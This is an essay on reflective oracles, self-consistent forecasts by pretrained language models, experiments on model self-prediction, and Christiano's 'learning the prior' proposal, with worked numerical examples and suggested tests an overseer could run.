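The rules for reflective oracles allow more than one oracle. Consider a program that repeats the oracle's answer to the question "Is this program more likely than not to output 1?" If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, so yes is correct. Always answering no is correct for the same reason, and the rules also allow answering yes or no with equal probability.

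This freedom affects decisions when agents need to coordinate. Suppose two AI systems must each choose one of two data formats, and the result is worth 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Under one oracle, each system predicts that the other will choose the first format, and both choose it. Under another, both choose the second. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a consistent set of beliefs that all the players know about, and in this example that selection determines whether the policy of always using the first format is worth 1 or 0.

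Meulemans and colleagues say it is unclear whether their inductor is unique even with fixed prior weights. They also prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent thinks its policy is best and never sees anything to contradict those beliefs. So requiring beliefs to be mutually consistent rules out very little. An overseer who wants a reflective prior has to choose an oracle as well as a universal machine, and the theory guarantees consistent predictions only if the other agents use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues list this as a limitation, because it amounts to settling the agents' agreement in advance.

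### What a pretrained model does instead

A pretrained language model has some of the features of a reflective prior. When trained on transcripts of AI agents at work, it predicts both the agents' actions and the responses to them. Newer training data also describe earlier models, so the model's hypotheses include worlds that contain systems like itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a network trained on data from agents who predict one another always returns a forecast, because it does not simulate the agents and so cannot get stuck in a loop. The model can then use written reasoning to work through a few levels of "I expect that you expect". In their view, this reasoning adds no new information, but the extra computation can still help an imperfect predictor.

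But next-token training does not test whether a forecast would still be right after others reacted to it. Suppose drivers read a model's forecast $f$ of the probability that a road will be congested, and enough of them stay away to make the true probability $0.9-0.8f$. A model trained on old records in which the road was congested 90% of the time forecasts 0.9, which lowers the true probability to 0.18. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. Minimizing log loss on the old records does not train the model to give that forecast, because the drivers in those records had not seen any forecast.

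Retraining can help if the new data include people's reactions. After the first forecast, the model would learn to predict 0.18, which would raise the probability of congestion to about 0.76. The next forecasts would be 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66, getting closer to 0.5 each time. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that raising the forecast by 0.1 lowered the true probability by more than 0.1, the swings would grow instead.

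Other situations have several self-consistent forecasts. A forecast that a bank is safe can keep depositors calm, while a forecast of a bank run can cause one. A model might give either, depending on what its training data contain about similar banks. Accuracy alone does not favour either forecast, so the overseer should treat publishing one as a choice and judge that choice by its consequences.

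A network is easier to contradict than a reflective oracle. Anyone with a copy of the weights can use Putnam's construction to contradict the network's forecasts, and the network can do no better than answer 1/2 every time. A program that applies the same construction to a reflective oracle gets a random answer at the critical point, so the program's behaviour really is random and 1/2 is the correct forecast.

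Meulemans and colleagues say that training networks to approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simplicity is still an open problem. They also expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth, and do not know whether this would make predictions slightly or much worse. The error bounds discussed earlier do not settle this, because Suwandi keeps the agent's policy separate from the world model and sets aside problems of self-prediction.

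### Can models predict themselves and their copies?

Experiments on self-prediction have had mixed results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained several older models, including GPT-4o, to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, and its predictions remained accurate after the researchers changed how it behaved. However, the models succeeded on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in training.

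In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences themselves. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from the answers of another model with almost the same knowledge. An overseer therefore can't assume that what a model says about itself is based on anything an outsider couldn't learn by observing it.

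A copy's behavior is harder to predict when the prediction can change it. Some models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment seemed to cooperate because of the prompt's wording, whereas the agents in the theory cooperate only after evidence makes it likely that they face a copy.

An overseer could test for reflective consistency by having a model predict how often its copies will cooperate, telling the copies the prediction, and counting how many cooperate. If the forecast is 70% and only 40% cooperate, the forecast is inconsistent with how the copies respond to it. The overseer could then try other numbers. If the cooperation rate changes smoothly with the announced figure, at least one figure from 0% to 100% must match the rate that results from announcing it. This procedure finds a consistent answer to one question at a time, while a reflective oracle is consistent on every question at once.

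### Learning a considered prior

None of this shows what an overseer would believe after long reflection. A prior can be perfectly consistent about other reasoners and still contain assumptions no sensible person would accept. The most relevant proposal for the considered prior is Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), which responds to the complaint that neural networks generalise from the wrong prior.

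The usual approach is to train a network on known cases and trust it on new ones. Christiano proposes to search for a set of background assumptions $Z$, written so that people can use it, that makes human judgments predict the known cases well. If each known case has a description $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, the best assumptions are

$$Z^*=\arg\max_Z\Big[\log_2P_H(Z)+\sum_i\log_2P_H(y_i\mid x_i,Z)\Big].$$

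Here $P_H(Z)$ is how plausible people find the assumptions before seeing the data, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,Z)$ is the probability they would give to the outcome if they accepted $Z$. People then use $Z^*$ to judge a sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate those judgments on other cases of the same kind. This way people use $Z^*$ to decide how patterns in the old data extend to the new cases, instead of leaving that to the network.

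For example, suppose an overseer has records of past projects and wants to predict whether new ones will succeed. The table compares three possible assumptions, using invented numbers. The first column of figures is $-\log_2P_H(Z)$, measured in bits, which is higher for less plausible assumptions. The assumption with the lowest total is best.

| Assumption | Cost of implausibility | Log loss on 20 projects | Total | Total for 40 similar projects |
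|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced teams usually succeed | 3.3 | 14 | 17.3 | 31.3 |
| Long press releases make projects succeed | 13.3 | 8 | 21.3 | 29.3 |
| Firms write long press releases after a success | 5.6 | 8 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

A network that simply fits the records would learn that long press releases go with success, and might approve any new project that had one. People find the second assumption, that press releases cause success, hard to believe, but the records of 40 projects would still make it more probable than the first. The third assumption fits the records as well as the second and is much more plausible. Someone who accepts it would not expect a press release written in advance to help a new project.

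The method still relies on a network to find good assumptions among an enormous number of possibilities, and the network's biases affect which ones it finds. It also relies on a network to imitate the resulting judgments, although people can check a random sample of these. A larger problem is that useful background assumptions about the world could fill a library, so nobody could read them all or judge how plausible they are as a whole. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help people by breaking the evaluation into smaller questions or debating the disputed points. But a search for text that people rate as plausible may also find text that is merely persuasive.

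For policy approval, the records used to choose $Z$ must leave out whatever the policy is supposed to respond to, just as the prompt must.

### How would anyone check a guess at considered judgment?

In this scheme, a language model could propose assumptions, estimate how plausible people would find them, and predict the outcomes that people who accepted them would expect. It could also skip the scheme and directly predict what the overseer would believe after years of study. All of these estimates would reflect the biases of the training text, which mostly records first opinions and finished arguments, with far fewer records of one person changing their mind over several years.

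Researchers can compare a model's predictions with what people conclude after a short period of reflection, though not with their real considered judgment. Suppose 200 people rate a policy from 0 to 1, spend a month studying the arguments, and rate it again. Researchers give a model the first ratings and have it predict the second. If people's ratings move by 0.20 on average and the model's predictions are off by 0.12 on average, the model does better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. This would be useful evidence, though the effect of a month of study may be a poor guide to the effect of ten years.

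The martingale property gives another test, because a considered belief should already account for the good arguments the person would encounter. A model that estimates someone's considered probability at 0.6 should not also predict that the next argument would raise it on average. The overseer could also have the model simulate the same person hearing the arguments in different orders. If the simulated conclusions differ, either the model is unreliable or the person's reflection has more than one possible outcome. In the second case, there is no single considered prior, and the overseer would have to choose which way of reflecting to trust.
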